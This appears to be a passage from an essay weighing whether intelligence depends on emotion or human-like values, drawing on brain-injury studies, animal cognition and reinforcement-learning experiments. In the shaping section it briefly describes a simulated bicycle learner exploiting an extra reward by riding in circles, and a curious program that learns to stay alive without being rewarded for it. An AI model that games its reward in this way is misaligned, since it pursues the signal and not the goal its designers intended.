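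Elliot's trouble with restaurants resembles the frame problem, since he could list any number of facts but could not tell which mattered. Damasio proposed that people normally have feelings about each option, which help guide their choice. On this account, Elliot could still reason but had lost the feelings that used to narrow down what he had to reason about. His case supports Mitchell's view that emotion and intelligence are tightly integrated, although his test scores count against it.

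Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, suffered a similar injury when an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull. He still had preferences afterward, though strange ones. An early description reports that his memory was as good as ever, but that he would not have taken $1,000 for a few pebbles from an old river bed.

Two cases cannot establish Damasio's explanation. The damaged tissue may have several functions, so Elliot's indecision and his changed feelings could be separate effects of the same injury.

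### The Iowa Gambling Task

In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa published a card game designed to reproduce this kind of failure in the laboratory. It is now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. The player takes 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins play money, and some also lose it. The player's goal is to finish with as much money as possible, but nobody explains how the decks differ or when the game will end.

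The table shows what ten cards from each deck bring, based on the payoffs in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay more on each card but lose money in the long run. Over 100 cards, a player who drew only from A and B would lose about $2,500, while one who drew only from C and D would gain about $2,500.

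Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex preferred A and B throughout the game, even though some could say which decks were bad.

*Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes three explanations that the Iowa team considered. The patients might be unusually sensitive to rewards, insensitive to punishments, or insensitive to the future. To test these, the team made a version of the game in which the punishment came first and the reward later. Healthy players again learned to prefer the good decks, and the patients again preferred the bad ones. The patients did badly whichever came first, so the team concluded that they were oblivious to the future consequences of their actions.

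In 1997 the team also measured tiny changes in sweat on the players' skin. Healthy players reacted more strongly before taking a card from a bad deck, apparently before they could explain what was wrong with it. The patients did not develop this reaction. Under Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, the body's response to past losses returns when a person considers a similar choice and steers them away from it, sometimes without their noticing.

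### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players knew so little. The Iowa team had asked open questions, such as what the player knew about the game, and people often leave out what they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire, stopping the game to ask them after 20 cards and then after every ten more. At each stop, students in the second group rated every deck, estimated what it paid on average, and named the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one.

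Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. Deck B looks excellent at first because its $1,250 loss comes near the end of the first ten cards, and players can't know about a loss that hasn't happened yet. So they counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid that player best so far. By this standard, most players could identify a good deck at every stop, including the first, and they were better at identifying good decks than at choosing them. Healthy people's success can therefore be explained without assuming an unconscious bodily warning.

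Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, answered that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin responses. They welcomed the finding that people are better at knowing which decks are good than at choosing them, because their hypothesis is about what happens between knowing and acting. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*, a later experiment, supports Maia and McClelland on the order of events. Healthy players' choices improved after they had learned about the decks, and the improvement did not depend on a difference in their bodily responses.

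None of this explains why the patients kept losing. Maia and McClelland think the patients may learn early that the $100 decks are good and then have trouble giving up the habit of choosing them when they turn out to be bad. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by reordering the cards so that the $100 decks no longer looked better at the start. Patients then did about as well as healthy people. In an earlier experiment by Edmund Rolls and his colleagues, patients with damage in the same part of the brain learned to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone. When the experimenters reversed the rule, the patients could report this but didn't change their behaviour.

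If this explanation is right, the patients may still care about winning but be unable to use what they know to change course. Emotion could still matter, since the shock of losing $1,250 may make other people do so. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* also points out that some critics wrongly assume that somatic markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning.

A computer program could win this game without any bodily reaction. Suppose it took ten cards from each deck and recorded the results. It would break even on those 40 cards, because two decks lose $250 each and the other two gain $250 each. It would then take its remaining 60 cards from C or D and finish about $1,500 ahead. Even if Damasio is right about people, a machine might do by keeping records what a human brain does by feeling. But keeping records is much harder in ordinary life, where there are countless options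 and their results don't come as clear numbers.

### Patients who start nothing

Some other patients seem to have lost the urge to do anything. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) described three people who had recovered from toxic damage to the brain. Scans showed injuries on both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep inside the brain. The patients had normal intellectual capacities and little or no difficulty moving. They hardly began anything of their own accord, but the problem disappeared for a while when someone prompted them.

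*Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) reports that such patients typically feel their minds are empty when nothing outside stimulates them. Such a patient might solve a puzzle his daughter gives him, then sit in silence until she speaks to him again.

*Disconnecting force from money* describes an experiment on whether these patients have trouble turning an expected reward into effort. The participants squeezed a handgrip in two tasks. In one, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze, and in the other, the amount of money they won depended on how hard they squeezed. The injury disconnected the patients' force from the money they could win, but they could apparently still adjust their grip when told how hard to squeeze.

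Shugar, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compared the condition to the way some people with Parkinson's disease suddenly freeze while walking. They suggest that something similar can happen when a person tries to start a thought. They too describe patients who struggle to begin but respond normally to outside cues.

These patients are the closest human equivalent to a machine that answers questions and has no projects of its own, such as the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose. They show that a person can lose nearly all initiative and keep the ability to reason. But their reasoning is of little use unless other people supply the questions.

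The comparison has limits. According to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, the condition often occurs together with problems in planning and self-control, although some patients have no such problems. All these patients also learned to talk, count and argue while they still had ordinary drives and curiosity, so their cases provide evidence about what a fully developed mind needs but little evidence about how a mind could develop.

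### When weaker emotions pay

*Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) reports a game in which patients with weak emotions did better than others. This is evidence that people don't always need emotion to make good decisions.

They studied 15 patients with damage to parts of the brain that are important for emotion, all of whom had done badly in the Iowa task. The comparison groups were 19 healthy people and 7 patients with injuries in areas not involved in emotion. Everyone started with $20 of play money, which they could exchange for a gift certificate at the end. In each of 20 rounds, they could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. If they bet, they either lost the dollar or received $2.50.

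A bet therefore returned ½ × $2.50 = $1.25 on average, compared with $1 for keeping the money. Someone who bet in all 20 rounds would finish with $25 on average, compared with $20 for never betting, and would have only about a 13 per cent chance of finishing with less than $20.

| | Patients with impaired emotion | Healthy people | Patients with other injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which they bet | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
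| Bets after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Bets after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average money at the end | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |
| Average that the odds predict | $24.20 | $22.90 | $23.00 |

The last row shows what each group would have earned on average with ordinary luck, given how often it bet. Each bet adds 25 cents on average, so a group that bet in 83.7 per cent of 20 rounds would gain about $4.20 on top of its $20. The patients with impaired emotion earned $2.90 more than the healthy people, but only about $1.30 of that came from their choices, and the rest came from luck with the coin tosses. How often people bet is therefore better evidence than how much they earned, and the patients clearly did better on that measure.

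All three groups bet often at first. The healthy people and the patients with other injuries then became more cautious, especially after losing, while the patients with impaired emotion kept betting often. Many people are similarly cautious outside the laboratory. Most people would refuse a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $150, although it is worth $25 on average.

There are two possible explanations for why the same patients did badly at cards and well at investing. Shiv and colleagues note that players knew the odds in the investment game but had to discover them in the Iowa task. Emotion may help when the odds are unknown and get in the way when a person could calculate. Alternatively, following Maia and McClelland's idea about habits, the patients may have kept doing what had seemed sensible at the start of each game, regardless of their losses. This lost them money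 in the Iowa task, where the decks that looked attractive were bad, and made them money in the investment game, where betting was right from the beginning. If so, the patients were not better investors in general.

Fear of losing would also have been more useful if the stakes had been higher. If a player had to bet all his money on each toss, every bet would still return $1.25 per dollar on average, but he would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of having any money left after 20 rounds.

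Other research also suggests that the effect of emotion depends on the situation. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* compared 33 healthy people with 17 patients and found that decisions were less biased and more rational after damage to this part of the brain. In a trading simulation described in *Emotions and Cognition in Financial Decision-Making*, whether emotions helped or harmed healthy traders depended on what the market was doing.

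According to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2005), Bechara suggested that successful investors might be "functional psychopaths", who feel emotions less intensely or control them better. Shiv added that people with damage to the emotional side of the brain typically lose their jobs and friends, so few investors would want to be like these patients.

### Intelligence and psychopathy

Psychopathy is a set of lasting traits, including callousness, lack of remorse, deceitfulness and impulsiveness. People have these traits to different degrees, so researchers usually measure psychopathy as a score rather than treat it as a category. If people needed moral feeling to be intelligent, those with high scores should do much worse on intelligence tests. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who gave an influential early account of psychopathy, described the psychopath as "usually more clever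 than the average person". *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* quotes this description but adds that later research has not supported it.

*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 94 studies with 46,784 participants and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. If both traits follow bell curves, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people has the lower psychopathy score about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if the traits were unrelated.

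More intelligent people scored slightly higher on the part of psychopathy that covers charm and manipulation (correlation 0.14) and slightly lower on the part that covers lack of empathy and remorse (correlation −0.16). Each figure comes from a small number of studies, and their results varied a lot.

The figure for empathy and remorse is the most relevant to whether intelligence requires care for others. It is so small that many very intelligent people must feel little remorse. It also doesn't show that a lack of remorse makes anyone less intelligent, because another factor, such as a hard childhood, might affect both. Many of the samples came from prisons, and intelligent people with psychopathic traits may be better at staying out of prison.

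Like Armstrong's scientists, these people show that someone can be highly intelligent without being kind. But their example doesn't show that a person could become intelligent without any human-like values, because people with little remorse usually still want money, comfort and status, and nearly all of them learned to speak and reason from people who looked after them. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues also left out tests of emotional intelligence, so a critic who counts social judgement as part of intelligence could say that they measured only the abilities that depend least on moral feeling.

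### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

Studies of adults could miss effects that human values had earlier, in childhood or in the evolution of our species. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, looked for what sets human minds apart at an early age. They gave the same tests to children, chimpanzees and orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, and others were about the social world, such as learning a solution by watching someone else.

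The children were about two and a half years old, and the chimpanzees were ten on average, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. They did about equally well on the physical tests, but the children did better than both species of ape on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special social skills that appear early and allow us to learn from the people around us, not just more general intelligence than apes.

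The children's age helps explain the tie on the physical tests. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) reports that the researchers chose children of an age at which their physical skills are roughly equal to a chimpanzee's. Older children would have outperformed the chimpanzees on these tests. The social tests are more informative because children of this age were already ahead on them.

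The psychologist Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, argues that human thinking is different because people can learn through others and work with them, rather than because each person has more brainpower (Tomasello, 2007). People can share a goal and a plan for reaching it. For example, two children carrying a table both want it to reach the other side of the room, so if one loses her grip, the other waits. On this theory, creatures who are willing to share goals and information also teach each other, so each generation can start with what the last one knew, including numbers, maps and writing that a child could never have invented herself.

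Cooperative motives are an important part of this account. *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*, a review of one of Tomasello's books, describes experiments in which young children eagerly helped a clumsy experimenter, while apes helped only when they got food. According to the review, however, two creatures can show the same ability without using the same mental process.

If Tomasello is right, something like a wish to cooperate helped to make human intelligence possible. This is probably the best evidence in favour of human-like values in this research, but the argument has several gaps. Herrmann and colleagues tested what children and apes could do, not how much they cared about anyone. MacLean (2016) also separates the question of how culture has improved human thinking from the question of how humans became so cultural. A wish to cooperate might be part of the answer to the second question,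 but a newcomer might be able to use the culture without it, just as someone who doesn't care about other people can learn calculus from a textbook.

LeCun and Zador mentioned orangutans as intelligent animals that live largely alone, but Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared how well the two species solved problems in zoos, where their living conditions were similar, and the Sumatran orangutans did better. This fits the idea that animals with more chances to learn from others also evolve to be better at solving problems alone. But the Sumatran orangutans were also more cautious and less rough when they explored, which may have helped them. And with only two species, any other difference in their evolutionary history could be the cause. Even if social learning does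 explain the result, an animal can learn from its neighbours without being kind to them.

These studies all describe evolved brains, mostly human ones. Ravens match great apes on many physical and social tests, even though their last common ancestor with apes lived hundreds of millions of years ago, so similar abilities can arise in very different brains. This means that a trait of human or ape brains is not necessarily a requirement for intelligence. But ravens are social animals too, so they aren't evidence that intelligence is possible without a social life. Our ancestors may have needed to cooperate because no one lived long enough, or could remember enough, to discover much alone, a problem that a machine able to copy everything another machine has learned would not have.

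## Experiments that give artificial learners drives of their own

Researchers can add a single preference to a computer program and measure the difference it makes, which they cannot do with Damasio's patients.

Most experiments of this kind use reinforcement learning. After each action, the program receives a number called the reward. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward in total. Many programs also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. If a program gets a point for leaving a maze, it soon learns a high estimate for the last junction before the exit, then for the junction before that, and so on until it can find its way out by moving towards higher estimates. A value function is therefore a prediction of reward, not a value in the moral sense.

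Designers usually reward a program only for the result they want. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked whether a program's goals should be the same as its designer's, and noted that researchers seldom raise the question. The alternative is an internal reward, which differs from the designer's goal. For example, the program might get a small reward for going somewhere new. A simplified version of one of their experiments shows how such a reward can help the program, even though it may seem like only a distraction.

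### Food ten cells away

Suppose a robot stands at the closed end of a corridor, with food ten cells away. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the food and nothing for anything else. It has a map that shows the food, but it can plan only three moves ahead.

The robot can choose from eight plans, each made of three moves left or right. None of them reaches the food, so they all have a total reward of 0. The robot picks one at random, makes the first move and plans again. It wanders back and forth until it comes within three cells of the food by chance, when one of its plans has a total reward above 0. If a move into the wall leaves the robot where it is, the robot takes 59 moves on average to reach the food.

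Now suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.1 each time the robot enters a cell it has not visited. Three moves towards the food are then worth 0.3, more than any other plan, so the robot walks straight down the corridor and reaches the food in ten moves.

A robot that could plan ten moves ahead would do just as well without the extra reward, so the reward only makes up for poor planning. It could also do harm if the reward for entering a new cell were larger than the reward for food, because a robot in a large building might then explore every room before it ate.

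### Searching for the best reward

In the corridor experiment, the designer guessed which extra reward would help. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had a computer search for it instead. They distinguished between the reward an agent learned from and its fitness, which measured how well it had done by the end of its life. They compared evolution to a designer who cares only about fitness but can choose what the animal finds rewarding.

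They built a world of 36 squares. In each lifetime, food was in one corner and water in another, and the agent had to learn where they were. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry, but a meal satisfied it for only one step. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

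Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of rewarding the agent according to whether it was hungry and thirsty. Each lifetime lasted 75,000 steps. The table shows the rewards that led to the highest fitness.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the difference in the first row matters most. A hungry agent lost 0.04 less reward per step if it had drunk, although drinking didn't directly improve its fitness. Every set of rewards that outperformed the best set based on hunger alone also penalised thirst. But the penalty had to be close to the right size. Some agents with other rewards went thirsty much less often, but they spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

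In another experiment, food was kept in boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than doing nothing while hungry, so the agent practised on empty boxes and was ready when food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point. Singh and colleagues compare the period without food to childhood play.

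Singh, Lewis and colleagues found the largest difference in an experiment they published a year later in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They put an agent in a world with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. The agent could see the worm only when it was on the worm's square. Whenever it ate a worm, another appeared in one of the other two corridors. The agent could plan any number of steps ahead, but it did not remember which corridors it had just checked, and it expected worms where it had found them before.

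| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moved at random | 60.5 |
| For eating, and for actions it had not taken recently | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck and did far worse than one that moved at random. In the best combination, the reward for actions not taken recently had more than six times the weight of the reward for eating.

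Finding a good internal reward can take a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues compared thousands of reward functions, each over many lifetimes, before they found the best ones. The search found that water would be useful later and built this into the best reward for drinking, so the agent did not have to learn it. Evolution can run such a search over millions of lifetimes, but an engineer may need less computation to let one agent learn for longer.

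### When internal rewards stop helping

Sorg and colleagues tested whether internal rewards help agents because the agents' abilities are limited. They used the same three corridors, but let the agent see the worm and varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan.

An agent that could not plan moved at random, whatever its rewards were. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead could find a route to the worm from anywhere, and no internal reward could improve on a reward given only for eating. For agents between these extremes, a reward for actions not taken recently helped greatly, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never gain from an internal reward.

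Guidance matters less as the searcher becomes more powerful, as in the example of the 1,000 plans. A superintelligence might therefore benefit from internal rewards only on problems too large for it to plan all the way through.

The reward that helps depends on what the agent does badly. In another of their experiments, the shortest route to the food led through a dark room two squares long. The agent could not tell the two squares apart, so it kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best internal reward penalised it for being in places where its predictions were often wrong. The agent then took the longer route around the room and ate more than six times as often as when it was rewarded only for eating. It also needed a small reward for rarely tried actions, because a new agent predicts badly everywhere and might otherwise have avoided learning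 about anything.

Sorg and colleagues designed these worlds to have the problems that the rewards solved. They also tried a standard task designed by others, in which a program swings a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. A reward for the tip's height helped at nearly every level of detail in the program's representation of the arm's position. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, they later proposed adjusting an agent's reward during its life instead of fixing it in advance.

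### Extra rewards that leave the goal unchanged

An extra reward can also lead a learner away from the designer's goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. They rewarded it for riding towards the destination but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simple version with numbers. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move along a road and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal, a move forward earns a net 2 points and a move back still loses 1. The bicycle can therefore gain a point by going forward and back, and if it repeats this for long enough, it earns more than it would by reaching the goal.

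Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that cannot cause this problem. They proved that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward for every move is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the situation before the move, and s′ is the situation after it.
- Φ is the potential, a number that the designer gives to each situation. It is usually higher for situations that look more promising.
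- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. It sets how much a reward on the next step counts compared with the same reward now.
- F is the extra reward, which the designer adds to the ordinary one.

In the bicycle example, γ is 1. The designer could set potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for places closer and closer to the goal. A move forward would then earn an extra 3 points, and a move back would lose an extra 3. Going forward and back would still lose 2 points overall, as it did before the designer added the potentials.

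The theorem works because the extra rewards cancel out along any route. Over three moves, with each later reward discounted, they add up to

[γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)] + γ[γΦ(s<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>1</sub>)] + γ²[γΦ(s<sub>3</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>2</sub>)] = γ³Φ(s<sub>3</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)

The potentials of the places in between cancel out. If γ is less than 1, the first term on the right also shrinks towards zero as the journey continues, leaving −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), which depends only on where the learner started. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

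Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward has this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

An extra reward of this kind could help the robot in the corridor. If each cell had a potential 0.1 higher than the one before it, the robot would earn 0.1 for each step towards the food and lose 0.1 for each step away. But the designer would have to know where the food was to set the potentials. A reward for entering unvisited cells doesn't require that knowledge, though it has no such guarantee.

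Extra rewards of the form Ng and colleagues described are more like advice than new values. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potentials as its estimates of future reward. With experience, the learner replaces these initial estimates with better ones, and the influence of the advice fades.

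For this reason, Singh and colleagues argue that such rewards could not replace the ones they found. In the world with boxes, the advice might fade before any food appeared. In the world with worms, the best policy the agent could work out from a reward for eating got it stuck, so a guarantee to preserve that policy was useless. Advice may also help less in practice than in simple examples. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 test on a humanoid robot, found that rewards of this form made learning only slightly faster than ordinary extra rewards did. Their main advantage was that results depended less on how large the designer made the rewards.

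### Learning from curiosity alone

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained programs in 54 environments, including 48 Atari video games, with no goal from the designer and no reward except for curiosity. Each program tried to predict what would follow from its actions and got a larger reward the more wrong it was, so the largest rewards came in places it did not yet understand. The researchers recorded the game scores but did not use them in training. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it could have revealed that losing was bad.

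The programs scored higher than random play in about three quarters of the Atari games when they learned which features of the screen to predict, and in 70 per cent when a fixed random network chose the features. Random play is a low standard, but in some games the programs scored about as well as those trained on the score. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a program discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious programs controlled both sides in the tennis game Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game software stopped working properly.

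In the game Breakout, curiosity can lead to a high score. The player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and the pattern of remaining bricks becomes harder to predict as the wall breaks up. Losing the last life restores the original wall, which the curious program has seen many times. So the program learned to stay alive although it had no reward for surviving. This fits Hinton's argument that survival can be a means to almost any goal, but a program this simple could learn to stay alive without understanding death.

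In a few games, curious programs did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity worked in other games partly because designers keep players interested by rewarding them with new things to see. Curiosity may help less in places that aren't designed this way, such as factories or hospitals.

Burda and colleagues then tested curiosity together with a goal, in a virtual maze with nine rooms. The program started in the room furthest from the goal and got a reward only for reaching it. Without curiosity, the program never found the goal in any trial, but with curiosity it typically learned to reach it every time. They also chose five Atari games in which rewards are rare, and curiosity improved the score in four. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, similarly argues that curiosity helps most when rewards are rare or deceptive.

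In another version of the maze, Burda and colleagues added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. No program can learn to predict a random channel, so changing the channel never stopped being rewarding. The television drastically slowed learning, although some programs learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

A person would probably get bored of changing channels at random. One remedy is to reward a program for improving its predictions instead of for making errors, so that a television it cannot learn to predict gives it no reward. Another is to use human judgements of what is interesting. In the dark room, the best reward that Sorg and colleagues found penalised persistent errors, which is nearly the opposite of what Burda and colleagues did. Attraction to the unpredictable and aversion to it were each useful in some circumstances.

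### Searching for novelty

An extra reward helps when the designer's goal gives a learner too little guidance. Sometimes the goal gives bad guidance, and ignoring it may work better. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this idea in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) by evolving programs to steer a simulated robot through a maze.

The obvious method is to keep the programs whose robots finish closest to the exit, change them slightly and try again. But if a dead end is separated from the exit only by a wall, robots that drive into the dead end finish very close to the exit, while those on the correct route may have to move away from the exit first. The method then keeps the programs that lead to the dead end and discards the promising ones.

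Lehman and Stanley instead kept the programs whose robots finished in places unlike those earlier robots had reached. Once a few robots had reached the dead end, reaching it again was no longer new. This method solved mazes in which selecting for closeness to the exit usually failed. Burda and colleagues describe the method as a close relative of curiosity and say that ignoring the objective often leads to much more interesting solutions.

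The result is about how to search for a program, not which drives the program should have. Lehman and Stanley selected for novelty, but they didn't reward any individual robot for it. A maze also suits this method because it has few different places to finish, and one of them is the exit. A search for a new medicine, by contrast, has an enormous number of molecules to cover, and most of the new ones will be useless.

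### Networks with needs

Curiosity does not put a learner at risk, but Di Paolo thinks a system can care only if its existence is at stake. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) gave a neural network a limited kind of vulnerability. Damasio, who studied Elliot, thinks feelings are closely connected with homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body's internal conditions, such as temperature, compatible with life.

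In one example, a network sorts images of handwritten digits. The digits can excite or inhibit the network, and this changes its learning rate, which is the size of the adjustments it makes as it learns. What the network does with the digits therefore affects its own ability to learn.

Man and colleagues tested networks of this kind on a problem in which the correct answers changed over time, as if images of a 3 came to be labeled 7. The homeostatic networks adapted better than ordinary ones, especially when the labels changed fastest. They also did better when the speed of change varied.

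The experiment supports the idea that a learner can become more flexible when its own decisions affect it. But a network might adapt well only because its learning rate changes at the right times, and an engineer can program the rate to rise after mistakes without giving the network any needs. A low learning rate is also very different from death. *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026), which cites this experiment, connects homeostasis with efficiency and robustness, but a network could have both qualities without caring what happened to it.

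### How human the useful drives were

Several of the drives that helped have counterparts in people and other animals. We feel thirst, and children play before they need the skills that play teaches them. Singh and colleagues note that hungry rats sometimes explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and that monkeys work for hours on mechanical puzzles for no reward. Children start to explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that it leads to food.

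Other useful drives were ones few people have, such as wanting to perform whatever action they have gone longest without performing, or to raise the tip of a jointed arm. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the claim that a limited learner needs some preferences besides its designer's goal than to the claim that these preferences must be human-like. Curiosity is the human-like value with the best support. The experiments provide no evidence about kindness or fairness, because nearly all the agents were alone.

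The drives were final goals for the agents but instrumental ones for their designers. In the world with boxes, the agent got its reward for opening a box whether or not there was food inside, just as a child can play without thinking about adult life. Singh and colleagues chose that reward only because it led to more eating later. For the curious program in Breakout, however, survival was instrumental, because the program had no reward for staying alive.

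A more intelligent agent might not need these drives as final goals. The robot in the corridor needed a reward for new cells because it could not work out that walking towards the food would eventually be rewarded. A superintelligence could work this out, and could explore, practise and gather water as means to whatever it wanted. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues cite, argue similarly that an animal with a perfect understanding of the world would leave more descendants if it wanted only descendants. Real animals lack that understanding, so it helps them to want food and sex as well.

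A learner has to acquire such understanding first, and curiosity may help. The programs in these experiments started with almost no knowledge. Before a language model starts reinforcement learning, it has already absorbed a great deal of human writing, including many explanations of why exploring is useful. It may therefore have less need for a built-in reward for novelty than those programs did.

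These results also do not refute the orthogonality thesis. Singh and colleagues' method works with any measure of success, so someone who wanted paperclips could use it to search for the rewards that led to the most paperclips. But the resulting machine might want to explore rather than to make paperclips for their own sake, and it might keep exploring after its owner had enough paperclips.

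## Experiments with and without human examples and human judgement

The drives in those experiments came from a designer or from a computer search. Machines can also pick up preferences from people. A program that copies expert Go players learns which positions experts like, and a language model learns from its training texts what their authors thought worth writing about. If human-like values help machines solve problems, removing this human material should make them worse at it. But the material also contains knowledge, so a machine that gets worse without it may be missing the knowledge rather than the values.

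### AlphaGo Zero

According to Quanta Magazine (2017), early versions of AlphaGo first learned to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs and then learned by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero, a new version from 2017, skipped the imitation stage. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that expert examples are often expensive or unavailable, and may limit how good a program can become.

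AlphaGo Zero begins with a neural network whose settings are random. For any board position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and a number that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. This number, the output of a value function, ranges from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move it looks ahead 1,600 times, mostly along moves the network rates highly, and averages the network's estimates for the positions it reaches. It then favours the move it has explored most often. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the program labels every position in the game 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training moves the network's estimates towards these labels and its move probabilities towards the search's choices.

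Suppose that players who reach a certain kind of position win three games out of four, and that a win is labelled 1 and a loss −1. Training minimizes the average squared difference between the network's estimate and the label, so the best estimate is the average label, (3 × 1 + 1 × −1)/4 = 0.5. The network learns that the position is good without any human explanation of why.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero played the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and won 100 games to 0.

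Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human experts. In a test, it chose the expert's move 60.4 per cent of the time. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network and at first played better too, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. A network that imitates experts also learns their mistakes.

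This comparison puts human examples at a slight disadvantage, because the second network learned only by imitation. AlphaGo Master, another version, started with human games and then improved through self-play with the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11. This match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games either, because Master also relied on hand-designed board features. Master had won all 60 of its games against top professionals, so learning from humans first had not kept it at a human level.

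AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and settled on some previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. It needed no human judgement of what good play looks like, but people supplied the rules, including the rule for deciding who has won.

### Reasoning without worked solutions

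The Chinese company DeepSeek tried something similar with a language model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, suspected that human ways of reasoning might prevent a model from finding better ones. They trained a base model, which had learned only to predict text, on mathematics, programming and logic problems without worked solutions. A computer checked the final answers and rewarded the model, which they named DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for each correct one and also for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

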